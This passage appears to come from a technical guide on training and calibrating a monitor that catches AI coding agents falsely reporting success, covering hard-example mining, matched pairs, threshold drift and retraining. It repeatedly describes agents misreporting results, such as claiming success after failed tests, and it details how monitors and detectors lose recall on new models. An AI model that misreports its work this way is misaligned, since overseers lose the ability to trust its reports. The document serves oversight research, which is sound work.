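The team should begin with the false reports its agents made without encouragement, and should label them carefully. Suppose a language model labels all 17,000 sessions, correctly flagging 90% of the 850 false reports and wrongly flagging 2% of the 16,150 honest sessions. It will flag 765 false reports and 323 honest sessions, so about 30% of its flags will be wrong. People can remove nearly all of these errors by reviewing the 1,088 flagged sessions. They should also read a sample of the sessions labeled honest, because 85 false reports will still be among them.

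If the team needs more bad examples, the next best source is sessions in which agents are under pressure to succeed. The team can give agents tasks whose tests can't all pass, vary how the user insists on success, and keep every session whether or not the agent tells the truth. Sessions in which an agent is told to misbehave, and sessions that are invented, are more useful for filling specific gaps, such as a kind of false claim that appears only three times in the real data. The team should run a word-counting classifier on these instructed and invented sessions before using them, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

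Mixing real and invented sessions can create one more shortcut. Suppose the team adds 500 invented false reports and 500 invented honest ones. Half of the invented sessions are bad, compared with 5% of the real ones, so a monitor can still improve its training score by recognizing invented text. To prevent this, the team can give each real false report 19 times the weight of a real honest session during training. Bad examples then make up half the total weight in both sources, so a session's origin no longer predicts its label.

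The team should keep some of the natural false reports out of training and use them for testing. A monitor tested only on misconduct that the team ordered or invented may score well just because it has learned to recognize the team's methods.

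## Matched pairs and hard examples

Suppose all the false reports in a training set come from model A and all the honest ones from model B. Model A writes "Everything checks out" in 90% of its reports, whether they are honest or false, and model B in 10%. A monitor that flags every report containing the phrase is right 90% of the time in training. On a new model that uses the phrase in half of its honest reports and half of its false ones, the same monitor is right 50% of the time.

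The phrase can mislead the monitor even when better evidence is available. Suppose the monitor can also compare the report with the command log, and it finds a contradiction in 80% of the bad transcripts and, by mistake, in 20% of the harmless ones. If the two cues are otherwise independent, the phrase multiplies the odds that a training transcript is bad by 0.9/0.1, or 9, while a contradiction multiplies them by only 0.8/0.2, or 4. The monitor therefore follows the phrase whenever the cues disagree, so its verdict depends only on the phrase. Its accuracy on the new model is still 50%, although the comparison alone would have been right 80% of the time.

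If each model supplies as many bad transcripts as harmless ones, the phrase appears in half of each class. A rule based on it then scores 50% in training, so training gives it no weight. The models can contribute different amounts, as long as the ratio of bad to harmless transcripts is the same for every model. If A supplies 1,000 transcripts of each kind and B supplies 200, the phrase appears in 77% of the bad transcripts and 77% of the harmless ones.

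Unmatched sources are common in real datasets. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, trained a small classifier on each of five collections of human and AI text. One collection combined AI answers from one dataset with human posts from a different source, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The classifier trained on it had an AUROC of 0.9999 on new text from the same collection, but between 0.69 and 0.87 on the other four. The mismatch may not be the only reason for the drop, since this classifier also had the smallest training sample, and another classifier trained on a different collection transferred about as badly.

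### A counterpart for every text

Using pairs that share a subject, length and format removes many more cues than balancing the models, which removes only the cues that identify the model that wrote a transcript. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text, builds its training data from such pairs. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) start with documents that people wrote in 2021 or earlier and have a language model write a counterpart to each. They call the counterpart a synthetic mirror and the request for it a mirror prompt.

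For a restaurant review, the mirror prompt gives the name of the business, the number of stars and the length. For a student essay, the model first suggests a title for the original, then writes a new essay of the same length under that title. Some prompts make the model begin with the original's opening sentences, so that its style is closer to the author's and the pair is harder to tell apart. If a builder just asked for 10,000 essays, they would cover the model's default topics at its default length, and a classifier could learn to recognize those instead of the model's writing style.

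Mirrors can add their own giveaways, such as the opening line "Sure, here is an essay". The prompts forbid these, and a filter removes the ones that get through. In a later system, the company also hid 15% to 75% of the words in about half of the training examples, so that the classifier couldn't depend on a few telltale phrases.

Pangram's detector looks for authorship, so its pairs match in content and differ in who wrote them. A misconduct monitor needs pairs with the same author and different conduct. If the coding team paired each real honest session with an invented dishonest one, the monitor would learn to recognize invented sessions instead of misconduct.

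### Searching a large pool for mistakes

More mirrored pairs stopped helping fairly soon. Emi and Spero trained classifiers on random samples of increasing size, and performance leveled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of text, or about 400,000 in all. With 100,000 examples of each kind, accuracy still didn't get above 98%. They had about 28 million human documents, but writing a mirror for every one would have cost far too much. So they searched the pool for the documents most worth adding:

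1. Train a classifier on a random sample of human documents and their mirrors, with about 40,000 examples of each kind of text.
2. Run the classifier on the rest of the human pool.
3. Collect up to 10,000 documents of each kind that the classifier wrongly calls AI-written.
4. Write a mirror for each of them, and add both the documents and the mirrors to the training set.
5. Retrain, then repeat from step 2 until a new round brings no improvement.

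This is called hard negative mining. A hard negative is a harmless example that looks bad. The mirrors in step 4 are important because without them the added texts would all be human, and the classifier could reduce its mistakes by labeling more texts of every kind as human.

Mining also greatly reduces the number of mirrors that have to be written. The first classifier wrongly flagged 2.29% of human documents, so a random sample would need about 3.5 million documents to include 80,000 such mistakes. Adding the whole sample to the training data would require about 3.5 million mirrors instead of 80,000.

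Emi and Spero set aside about 4 million human documents to measure the false positive rate before and after mining.

| Kind of text | Before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Questions and answers | 2.52% | 0.009% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Student writing (in training, but not mined) | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Email (absent from training) | 6.60% | 0.00% |
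| All kinds, weighted by size | 2.29% | 0.02% |

The email result is the most relevant to a monitor that must work on unfamiliar data, but the exact figure is doubtful. Elsewhere, Emi and Spero report a false positive rate of 0.8% on email for a classifier trained on examples mined from other kinds of text, with no email in its training set. Even 0.8% would be a large improvement on 6.60%.

A classifier can also lower its false positive rate just by flagging less, and Emi and Spero don't report recall before and after mining with these figures. At a 1% false positive rate, the finished detector caught at least 99.6% of the text from each of seven models absent from its training data, so it missed little. But some of the seven are closely related to well-known models. For example, Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and MythoMax is derived from Llama 2. Emi and Spero also don't report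 how the classifier did on these models before mining, and it might have done just as well. The low false positive rates are therefore better evidence for mining than the recall on new models is.

### Tests by outsiders

All of those figures come from the company. In August 2025, the economists Jabarian and Imas tested several detectors independently in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages in six genres and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Pangram flagged none of the human novels, blogs or résumés. Its highest false positive rate was 0.75%, on restaurant reviews, and it missed at most 2% of any one model's text in any genre.

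For these results, Jabarian and Imas used the test data itself to pick the best threshold for each detector and genre. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and no customer could have known them in advance. When they used fixed thresholds instead, Pangram's errors on medium and long passages stayed close to zero.

In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI gave Pangram a harder test, using 495 human passages and text from three recent models, including GPT-5.5. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught all 297 AI passages that came from a short, plain prompt. But when the models were given five passages by a real author and imitated the style, Pangram missed 10% of their text overall and 25% of their scientific writing. The mirror prompts that Emi and Spero describe each draw on a single document, so imitations based on five passages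 may have been unlike most of Pangram's training data.

GPTZero, a rival detector, did almost as well on all three kinds of text. According to Epoch AI, it relies on how predictable the words are and how much that varies across the text. The test therefore doesn't show that mining is the only way to get very few false alarms.

Pangram's newest version, Pangram 4, released in July 2026, has even lower error rates, again by the company's own measurements. It wrongly flags 0.0041% of human documents and catches 99.66% of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents* (2026). Pangram 4 is also six times larger than the previous version, so we can't attribute the improvement to better data alone.

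The low false positive rates depend on what counts as a positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirms that Pangram rarely gave an "AI" verdict on essays from before ChatGPT, but the rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high false positive rates for Pangram under definitions of AI text that don't depend on the text's origin. Mining refines the boundary for one definition, so if the coding team later decides that vague claims of success count as false reports, it will have to find new hard examples.

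Error rates also still vary by type of text. The *Pangram 3.3* model card (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.49% for poetry and 0.01% for biomedical papers. It also lists technical manuals, lists and templated writing as more likely to cause false positives.

### Mining the misses

The same search can find AI text that a classifier misses. In *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) describe their entry in a contest based on the RAID benchmark. Their first classifier had very few false positives on RAID, but its recall was poor because the AI text in its training data came only from modern chat models, while RAID includes text from much older models, such as GPT-2.

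They ran it on the AI texts in RAID's training set and picked the 50,000 with the largest errors. They added these hard positives and the 50,000 corresponding human texts to the training data, then retrained. The retrained detector came second on RAID's ordinary texts and tied for first on texts disguised to avoid detection.

The gain in recall came with more false positives. Emi and colleagues accepted this for the contest but not for the product they sell, where text from GPT-2 hardly matters. The contest also tested detection on models whose text was in the mined data, so its results are weak evidence of performance on unseen models.

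Adding the examples that the first classifier missed changes the mix of training data without anyone choosing the new proportions. The worse the classifier did on a model or subject, the more examples from it end up in the next training set. This resembles giving extra weight to the worst-performing domain, but it doesn't require domain labels.

Hard positives are much scarcer than hard negatives in misconduct data. A service can have millions of harmless transcripts and only a few hundred bad ones, so a team will usually gain more by searching for false alarms. It can still read the bad transcripts its monitor missed and commission more like them.

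### Why easy examples stop teaching

Most training examples have almost no effect once a classifier can handle the easy ones. Let $s$ be its score for a transcript, $p$ the probability it computes from that score, and $y$ the label, which is 1 for bad and 0 for harmless. With the usual loss $\ell$, the size of the correction that an example causes is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} = p - y$$

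A harmless example with $p = 0.001$ pushes the score by 0.001, and one with $p = 0.9$ pushes it by 0.9. In a batch of 24 examples with a single hard one, that example provides about 97% of the push. If only one example in 500 is hard, 95% of batches of this size contain none, and the classifier learns almost nothing from them. This fits what Emi and colleagues saw in training, where several batches in a row had almost no loss and then one had a very large loss.

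*Curriculum learning* means controlling the order or difficulty of training examples. The classic version starts with easy examples and moves to harder ones. Pangram's method is similar, with a random sample first and increasingly difficult texts later.

A simpler method keeps the same examples and changes their weights. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train a classifier briefly and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second classifier with a weight of $\lambda$ on those examples:

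$$J = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

The stock phrase from the beginning shows why this can work even if nobody knows that the phrase is a problem. With 1,000 bad transcripts from A and 1,000 harmless ones from B, a first monitor that flags every report containing the phrase misses 100 bad reports without it and wrongly flags 100 harmless reports with it. With $\lambda = 9$, the 100 bad reports without the phrase weigh as much as the 900 with it, and the 100 harmless reports with the phrase weigh as much as the 900 without it. The phrase then no longer predicts which transcripts are bad, so the second monitor has to use the command log.

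The weight has to be about right, however. With $\lambda = 50$, the phrase appears in only 15% of the bad examples by weight, so the second monitor would learn to treat it as a sign of honesty. Liu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ using a small validation set with group labels, which they found essential. The method also needs some examples that break the pattern. If A had used the phrase in every report and B never had, the first monitor would have made no mistakes to reweight.

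Across two image tasks and two text tasks, the method raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 points and lowered overall accuracy by 4.2. The worst-group gain was about three quarters of the gain from group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training data. The method also did much better than one that reselects the highest-loss examples in every batch. In one of the text tasks, recognizing toxic comments, ordinary classifiers learn to treat mentions of certain religions or races as toxic. A harmless comment about Muslims is then a hard negative, much like an honest report that sounds evasive.

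### When easy data is enough

Easy examples are sometimes better to collect than hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, such as high-school science followed by college science. Training on easy data usually provided 70% to 100% of the improvement that came from training on hard data, even when the only trained part was a linear probe. Martin and Roger used the same kind of ratio for cyberattack conversations. Hase, Bansal and colleagues' explanation is that the model already has the knowledge and the examples only bring it out. Because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes, spending a fixed budget on easy questions can produce better results.

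Later studies have been less favorable to easy data. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. Training on one level helped most on the neighboring levels, but no single level, easy or hard, was enough for the whole range. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the model did worse than it had before this training.

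Part of the disagreement may be about the meaning of "easy". Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these have little to do with what is difficult for language models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a measure based on a model's own errors.

Results from other kinds of training are mixed too. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on hard problems also improved performance on easy ones, but not the reverse. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) had a small model learn from a larger one and found that grade-school and very hard math problems led to final scores within two points of each other. The paper still recommends a range of difficulties.

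These experiments all taught models to answer questions. For a monitor, the main danger of easy examples is that a shortcut and the real cue lead to the same label. A confident report of success after a failed test is an easy example because a monitor can label it correctly from either the confidence or the failure. A confident report that is true is harder for a monitor that relies on tone, and it shows that tone is the wrong cue. Easy examples may be enough for a large model that already understands the misconduct from a description, but a small classifier learning from labels alone probably needs more hard ones.

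Which examples to keep also depends on how much data there is. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) finds that, for a simple linear classifier, it is best to keep the hard examples when data is abundant but the easy ones when it is scarce, because the classifier first has to learn roughly where the boundary lies. Pangram, with 28 million documents, clearly had abundant data. The coding team has about 850 false reports, which may well be scarce, so it shouldn't discard its obvious cases.

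### When the label is the mistake

Searching for a classifier's mistakes also turns up mislabeled examples. After a language model labels the coding team's 17,000 sessions and people review everything it flags, 16,235 sessions are labeled "honest", but 85 of them are actually false reports. Suppose the first monitor flags 80% of these false reports and 1% of the truly honest sessions. It will flag 68 false reports and about 162 honest sessions, and all 230 will look like false positives. About 30% of these mined examples are mislabeled, compared with 0.5% of all sessions labeled honest.

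A better monitor makes this worse. If it flagged only 0.1% of the truly honest sessions, it would flag about 16 of them along with the same 68 false reports, and 81% of the "hard negatives" would have wrong labels. Reweighting also amplifies the errors: with a weight of 9, the 68 mislabeled sessions would count as much as 612 ordinary ones, all teaching the monitor that false reports are honest. The team has only 765 correctly labeled false reports to counteract them.

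Pangram mostly avoids this problem because documents from 2021 or earlier are almost certainly human. The coding team can avoid it by having a person reread every mined session before adding it to the training set. Rereading all 230 sessions takes a few days, and the 68 false reports it uncovers are valuable hard positives.

Mined examples also reflect the weaknesses of the classifier that found them. Text that is hard for one classifier can be easy for another, as Tolstykh and colleagues found with their two detectors. If the team mines with one monitor and later switches to another architecture, many of the examples may no longer be hard. The team could mine with two or three different monitors and prioritize the sessions that more than one gets wrong. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar precaution to find prompts that lead a model to give harmful answers.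 Three classifiers vote on each answer, so one classifier's odd mistakes have less influence.

Mining can also bring back the imbalance between models. Suppose model A supplies 1,000 bad and 1,000 harmless transcripts, and the search adds 500 harmless ones, all from A. Now 60% of A's transcripts are harmless, and the monitor can gain a little accuracy by labeling anything that sounds like A as harmless. Each mined transcript therefore needs a counterpart from the same model with the opposite label, preferably on the same task.

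### Choosing texts across datasets

Thorat's contest entry keeps difficult texts and discards those that are probably noise. Thorat argues that ordinary hard mining can't distinguish difficult texts from corrupted ones. The final layer of each of the five small classifiers has random weights drawn from a learned distribution, so running the same text several times gives different scores. The average is the classifier's final score, and the spread measures its uncertainty.

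Each classifier then votes on whether to include a text in the training set. It abstains if its spread is in the lowest or highest 5% for that classifier. Otherwise, it votes to reject the text if its verdict is wrong and its spread is below the median, and votes to keep it in all other cases. A text stays if at least three classifiers vote to keep it and no more than one votes to reject it.

Thorat applied this to the three collections whose classifiers had transferred best and kept about 1.17 million of 1.36 million texts. A larger classifier trained on the remaining texts, with an extra step to adjust its scores, averaged 0.974 over five measures and came second in the 2026 PAN contest. The winner scored 0.975, and the previous year's winning system scored 0.968.

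The classifier did well on unfamiliar text, but it isn't clear that the voting is the reason. Thorat doesn't compare the classifier with one trained on all 1.36 million texts. The training also used a loss that concentrates on the highest-scoring human texts and the lowest-scoring AI texts, which is itself a form of hard-example training. In earlier experiments reported in *DACTYL*, Thorat (2025) found that a loss of this type did slightly worse than the standard one on familiar text but better on unfamiliar text.

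The voting rule also conflicts with Pangram's approach. Under Thorat's rule, a classifier's confident mistake on a text counts against including it, but Emi and colleagues picked the 50,000 AI texts with the largest errors. Which approach is better probably depends on how reliable the labels are. Confident mistakes are the most useful examples if the labels are nearly certain. If many labels are doubtful, a confident mistake is more likely to be a labeling error, and a team that can't check by hand should leave the text out.

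Neither matched pairs nor hard examples fix an imbalance between sources. After filtering, 15% of the texts in Thorat's largest collection were AI-written, compared with 82% in another. A classifier that recognized only which collection a text came from could label about 80% of the texts correctly. The coding team should give bad and harmless examples equal total weight within each dataset it combines, as it would for real and invented sessions.

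Small classifiers like Thorat's are also useful for checking a dataset. One with only 4 million parameters had an AUROC of 0.967 on RAID, close to that of much larger detectors, and Thorat takes this as a sign that the benchmark contains superficial cues. A team can run the same check on its own data in an afternoon. If a tiny classifier can identify false reports almost as well as a large one, the examples are probably too easy or the pairs poorly matched.

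### Pairs for the false-report monitor

Few studies directly test hard-example training on misuse classifiers. The closest evidence comes from the toxic-comment experiments in *Just Train Twice* and Anthropic's finding that harmless chemistry questions made its weapons classifier more robust. Developers still use hard examples. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier whose developers generated 3,000 dangerous documents that look safe and 2,500 safe ones that look dangerous. Hard examples made up 7.8% of the final training set, but it is unclear how much they improved the classifier. Anthropic also found that examples can be too close to the line between harmful and harmless to label reliably.

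The coding team can make closer pairs than Pangram's, because it can rerun its agents. It can take a session in which a test failed, return the agent to the moment before its final report, and have it write the report ten times. If the agent misreports one failure in ten, about 65% of these sessions will produce at least one false report, and nearly all will produce an honest one. The team then keeps one of each from every session that produced both. The two reports share an author, a task and a log, so the monitor can't use any of these to tell them apart.

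These pairs alone would teach the monitor to ignore the log. In every pair, the log contains a failed test and only the false report claims success, so the monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every claim of success. The team should also include true claims of success from the same models on similar tasks. Suppose false reports have half of the total weight, admitted failures a quarter and true successes a quarter. A monitor that flags every claim of success is then right only 75% of the time, and so is one that flags every log with a failed test. To do better, a monitor has to compare the report with the log.

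Once the monitor has trained on these pairs, the team can run it on the remaining sessions, look for its mistakes, check those labels by hand, and add the mistakes to the training data with matched counterparts. One or two rounds are probably enough for a pool this small. A reasonable limit for these mined examples is a quarter of the training weight. The team should evaluate each round on randomly chosen sessions, since a monitor can improve on mined cases while getting worse on ordinary ones. It should search again when the new model's first transcripts arrive, because that model may write honest reports that look suspicious in ways the old models' reports never did.

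## Testing transfer and setting the threshold

The coding team now has its training data and wants to know, before the new model arrives, whether a monitor trained on it will work. Randomly splitting the labeled transcripts into 80% for training and 20% for testing is a poor test, because the same models appear in both sets and a monitor can do well by learning how those particular models word their false reports.

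Tests on random splits have greatly overstated how well detectors of AI-written text transfer. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, all of which had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on a random 20% of their data. One of these was the DeBERTa detector that did little better than guessing on new models' answers to ELI5. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the MAGE benchmark. At a 1% FPR, it caught 80% of AI text from the sources it had trained on. When they left one of the ten kinds of text out of training at a time, recall on the missing kind averaged 59%, although AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. Recall fell further when they switched benchmarks. A detector trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% of the AI-written reviews in its own benchmark but 3.4% of the AI text in MAGE.

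### Splitting the data

The team has ten training models from six families, plus a seventh family reserved for testing. It can use them in this order:

1. Set the seventh family aside. Remove from the training data any model that shares a base model with it or learned from its output.
2. Train six monitors, each without one of the six training families and its close relatives. Score each family with the monitor that never saw it, and use these scores to choose the training settings, the checkpoint (the point at which to stop training) and the threshold.
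3. Write down what counts as a pass.
4. Train the final monitor on all six families with the chosen settings.
5. Run it once on the seventh family, on the sessions with unfamiliar settings and on the five customers' fine-tuned versions.

The threshold from step 2 is only approximately right for the final monitor, because it was set using scores from six slightly different monitors. A team with more data could instead reserve one family permanently for validation.

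Sessions with a common origin have to stay on the same side of every train-test split. If an agent wrote ten alternative reports for one session, all ten go into training or all ten into testing. Shen and colleagues likewise kept all the reviews of a given paper together.

Looking at the final test set more than once makes the result too optimistic. Suppose the team has 20 checkpoints, each with a true recall of 50% on false reports. The seventh family supplies about 100 false reports, so chance moves each measured recall by about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to catch about 59%. The real inflation would be smaller, because every checkpoint is scored on the same transcripts and their errors would be somewhat correlated. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their Gemini probes from 100 random starting points and chose one version using validation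 data that they had deliberately drawn from a different distribution than the test data. The version that scored best on the test data often did much better than the one they had chosen, but they would have had no reason to expect that higher score in use.

The team must also choose a rule for setting the threshold. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) uses the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on validation data, then keeps it fixed for every unfamiliar source. Keeping it fixed is right, because an operator has a fixed threshold on release day. But balanced accuracy gives the miss rate and the FPR equal weight, even though the team has 19 honest sessions for every false report. Jabarian and Imas instead recommend choosing the highest acceptable FPR first, then finding the threshold that meets it.

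A 1% limit on the FPR is workable for this team. In 100,000 sessions with 5,000 false reports, a monitor with 60% recall at that limit would raise 3,000 correct flags and 950 incorrect ones. If only one session in 10,000 contained a false report, the limit would have to be far stricter. The team decides that a monitor passes if its FPR is at most 2% and its recall is at least 50% at the preset threshold.

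### Two sample sizes

Suppose a monitor flags none of $n$ harmless transcripts from one policy. If its true FPR is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest FPR that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the monitor flags none of 3,000 transcripts, the 95% upper bound on its flag rate is 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.02% takes about 15,000 transcripts with no flags. If the monitor flags three of the 3,000, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the bound rises to about 0.26%.

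A measured FPR of zero is therefore stronger evidence of a low true FPR when the sample is larger. The Pangram 3.3 model card by Masrour and colleagues lists 0.00% for both speeches and movie scripts, but the upper bound is 0.28% for the 1,058 speeches and 0.03% for the 9,989 scripts.

To check an FPR, people can read just the flagged sessions, since no others can be false alarms. They also need to know roughly what share of all sessions is harmless. Measuring recall takes much more work, because someone has to find the false reports that the monitor missed.

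All of this concerns one policy. More transcripts from that policy don't show how many other policies the monitor would fail on. The same formula works across policies if $n$ is the number of held-out policies tested, with the monitor passing on all of them, and $p$ is the share of policies on which it could still fail.

| Held-out policies, all passing | Share of policies that could still fail |
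|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The calculation assumes independent draws from one population, so it applies to fine-tuned versions from randomly picked customers but not to new releases. A pass on one model family is therefore very weak evidence that the monitor will work on the next developer's model. The six families in step 2 don't count as six passes, because each was used to test a different monitor.

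The team could test the false positive rate on 59 customers' versions, since people would need to read only the flagged sessions. Each version still needs enough harmless sessions to show that the rate is low. If the monitor flags none of 100 harmless sessions, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

### How a good monitor gets a bad threshold

A monitor can rank a new model's transcripts as well as it ranked the old ones and still raise too many false alarms or miss too many false reports at the old threshold. Suppose the scores of honest sessions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of false reports have the same distribution but with mean 2.33. The AUROC is 0.95, and a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%. One new model sounds more confident in every report, honest or false, and all of its scores are 1 point higher. Another sounds more hesitant,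 and all of its scores are 1 point lower.

| Model and threshold | AUROC | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old models, old threshold | 0.95 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Confident new model, old threshold | 0.95 | 9.2% | 84% |
| Hesitant new model, old threshold | 0.95 | 0.04% | 16% |
| Either new model, threshold reset | 0.95 | 1.0% | 50% |

The confident model would trigger so many false alarms that reviewers would notice within hours. The hesitant model is more dangerous because the monitor raises few or no alarms, which the team may mistake for good behavior. The FPR also changes by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A 1-point rise in scores multiplies an FPR of 1% by 9 and an FPR of 0.02% by about 28.

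Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this kind of drift in jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on which of four language models it monitored. Only the prompts changed in this experiment, but a new model's transcripts can shift the scores in the same way.

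They then reset the thresholds using harmless prompts from real users. For a linear probe on Llama 2, the FPR on these prompts fell from 19.8% to 4.0%, and average recall over twelve kinds of attack fell from 95% to 71%. The probe could never catch 95% of attacks at a 5% FPR on real traffic. It had reached that recall only by flagging about a fifth of the harmless prompts. With the FPR limited to 1%, its recall was 36%.

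Drift also occurred in the other direction. On Mistral, one detector flagged only 2.6% of real users' harmless prompts at its old threshold, and resetting the threshold raised its recall from 4% to 9%.

Length can have as large an effect as the source. One of the Gemini probes flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts but 1.9% of short ones at the same threshold. If a monitor behaves like this, the team can set a separate threshold for each range of session length.

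### Resetting the threshold after release

Resetting the threshold for a new model requires only harmless transcripts. These are available within hours of the model's release, because most of what it does is harmless, while a useful number of confirmed false reports takes much longer to collect. The team scores a sample of the harmless transcripts and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed.

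But the team can't assume that all the new traffic is harmless. If 5% of sessions contain false reports, most of the highest scores will belong to those sessions. In the normal-curve example, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic would have a recall of only 19%, compared with 50% for one that flags 1% of the harmless traffic.

Instead, reviewers can read the sessions in order of score, starting with the highest. In a sample of 1,000 sessions, about 950 are honest, so roughly ten honest ones should lie above the threshold. The reviewers stop at the tenth honest session, and its score becomes the threshold. In the example, they would read about 35 sessions, which takes a day at most.

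A threshold based on ten sessions is imprecise. The true FPR could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the team should repeat the exercise as traffic accumulates. For a limit of 0.02%, the team would need a sample of about 50,000 honest sessions to have ten above the threshold. Small errors can greatly affect recall. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that recall rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

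### When a new threshold isn't enough

Resetting the threshold can't help a monitor that ranks a new model's transcripts badly. The next easiest fix is to add a few labeled examples from the new model, but the evidence that this works is mixed.

Shen and colleagues used meta-learning to train their detector to adapt to one source after another from a few examples, then gave it ten human texts and ten AI texts of the kind missing from its training. Average recall at a 1% FPR rose from 59% to 63%, and to 69% when they combined the adapted detector with the original, which recovers about half of the loss. Using 5 or 50 examples of each class instead of 10 made almost no difference, so the meta-learning probably helped more than the examples did. On answers from ELI5, however, adaptation reduced recall from 66% to 48%, and even the combination was slightly worse than the original.

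Training on a whole validation set from the new source helped much more. On FAID, a benchmark with human, AI and mixed texts, it raised accuracy from 68% to 88% when both the subject and the generator were new. When only the generator was new, the detector was already 93% accurate without extra data. Training a detector on only a few examples is not a good substitute. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) reports only about 85% accuracy on RAID with 64-shot training.

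Feng and colleagues found with Swahili that 20 harmless examples can remove most of an anomaly detector's false alarms. A misconduct monitor also needs examples of misconduct. If 5% of the new model's sessions contain a false report, the team would have to read about 200 random sessions to find ten. Reading only the flagged sessions would be faster, but the team would find only the kinds of false report that the monitor already catches.

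One way to adapt a monitor to a new model is to retrain it using that model's unlabeled traffic. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) retrain a detector of AI-written text on texts of known origin and new, unlabeled texts. In one version, the detector must classify all the known human texts as human, but as few of the new texts as possible. An ordinary detector trained on one model's text caught 55% of another's, while the adaptive versions did about as well on new models as detectors trained on those models' text. The method relies on new human texts resembling the old ones. A new agent's honest sessions may not resemble those of earlier agents, and the method could then learn to flag everything the new agent does. The team would therefore first need a set of confirmed honest sessions from the new model.

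The team could also send uncertain cases to a larger prompted model while it collects better data. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. This cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. But the number of cases sent to the larger model depends on the same drifting scores. If the team sends every session that scores above a cutoff that 8% of honest sessions exceed, a 1-point rise in all scores would increase that share to about 34%. The team also needs to test the larger model separately on the new policy.

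### How often developers retrain

Full retraining is the most thorough but slowest remedy. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram, which was nearly perfect on older models, identified only 34% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram's own measurement at the time was 99.5%. Ren and colleagues can't explain the difference, but suggest their prompts or text length may be responsible.

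On May 13, ten weeks after the release, Pangram (2026) announced version 3.3 and acknowledged that some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. It issued two small corrections within five days. Ren and colleagues confirm that detection of GPT-5.4 improved significantly after the update.

A detector's recall doesn't always drop when a new model is released. GPTZero reported 95.0% recall on GPT-5 at a 1% FPR before it had trained on any GPT-5 text. After training on some, its recall was over 97%, according to Napier (2025), in *GPTZero detects GPT-5 even better in our August update*. The company reported both figures about its own product.

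Commercial detectors of AI text seem to get a new version every two or three months. Pangram 3.1 dates from January 16, 2026 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*), and Pangram announced version 3.2 on February 27 (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*). Version 3.3 followed in May and Pangram 4 in July. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, updated it on August 27, 2025 (University of Bristol, 2025, *Turnitin AI detection update*), and again that November.

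Updating a monitor can change its scores even if the monitored model stays the same. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warns that a student's draft and final version may get different scores if an update came between them, and that Turnitin doesn't redo old reports. The coding team should store the monitor's version with every score and reset the threshold after each retraining.

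Retraining every two months would be too slow as the team's only response to a new model. The team can reset the threshold in the first days, add examples over the first few weeks, and retrain fully every two or three months or whenever a test fails.

### The team's results

Suppose the team follows the five steps and gets the results below. The first row is a random split, included for comparison. The last column shows recall after resetting the threshold to a 1% FPR on each test set, which helps distinguish a bad threshold from bad ranking.

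| Test | False reports / honest sessions | AUROC | FPR at preset threshold | Recall at preset threshold | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the training sessions | 160 / 3,040 | 0.99 | 1.0% | 83% | 83% |
| Six families, each left out in turn | 800 / 15,200 | 0.97 | 1.0% | 63% | 63% |
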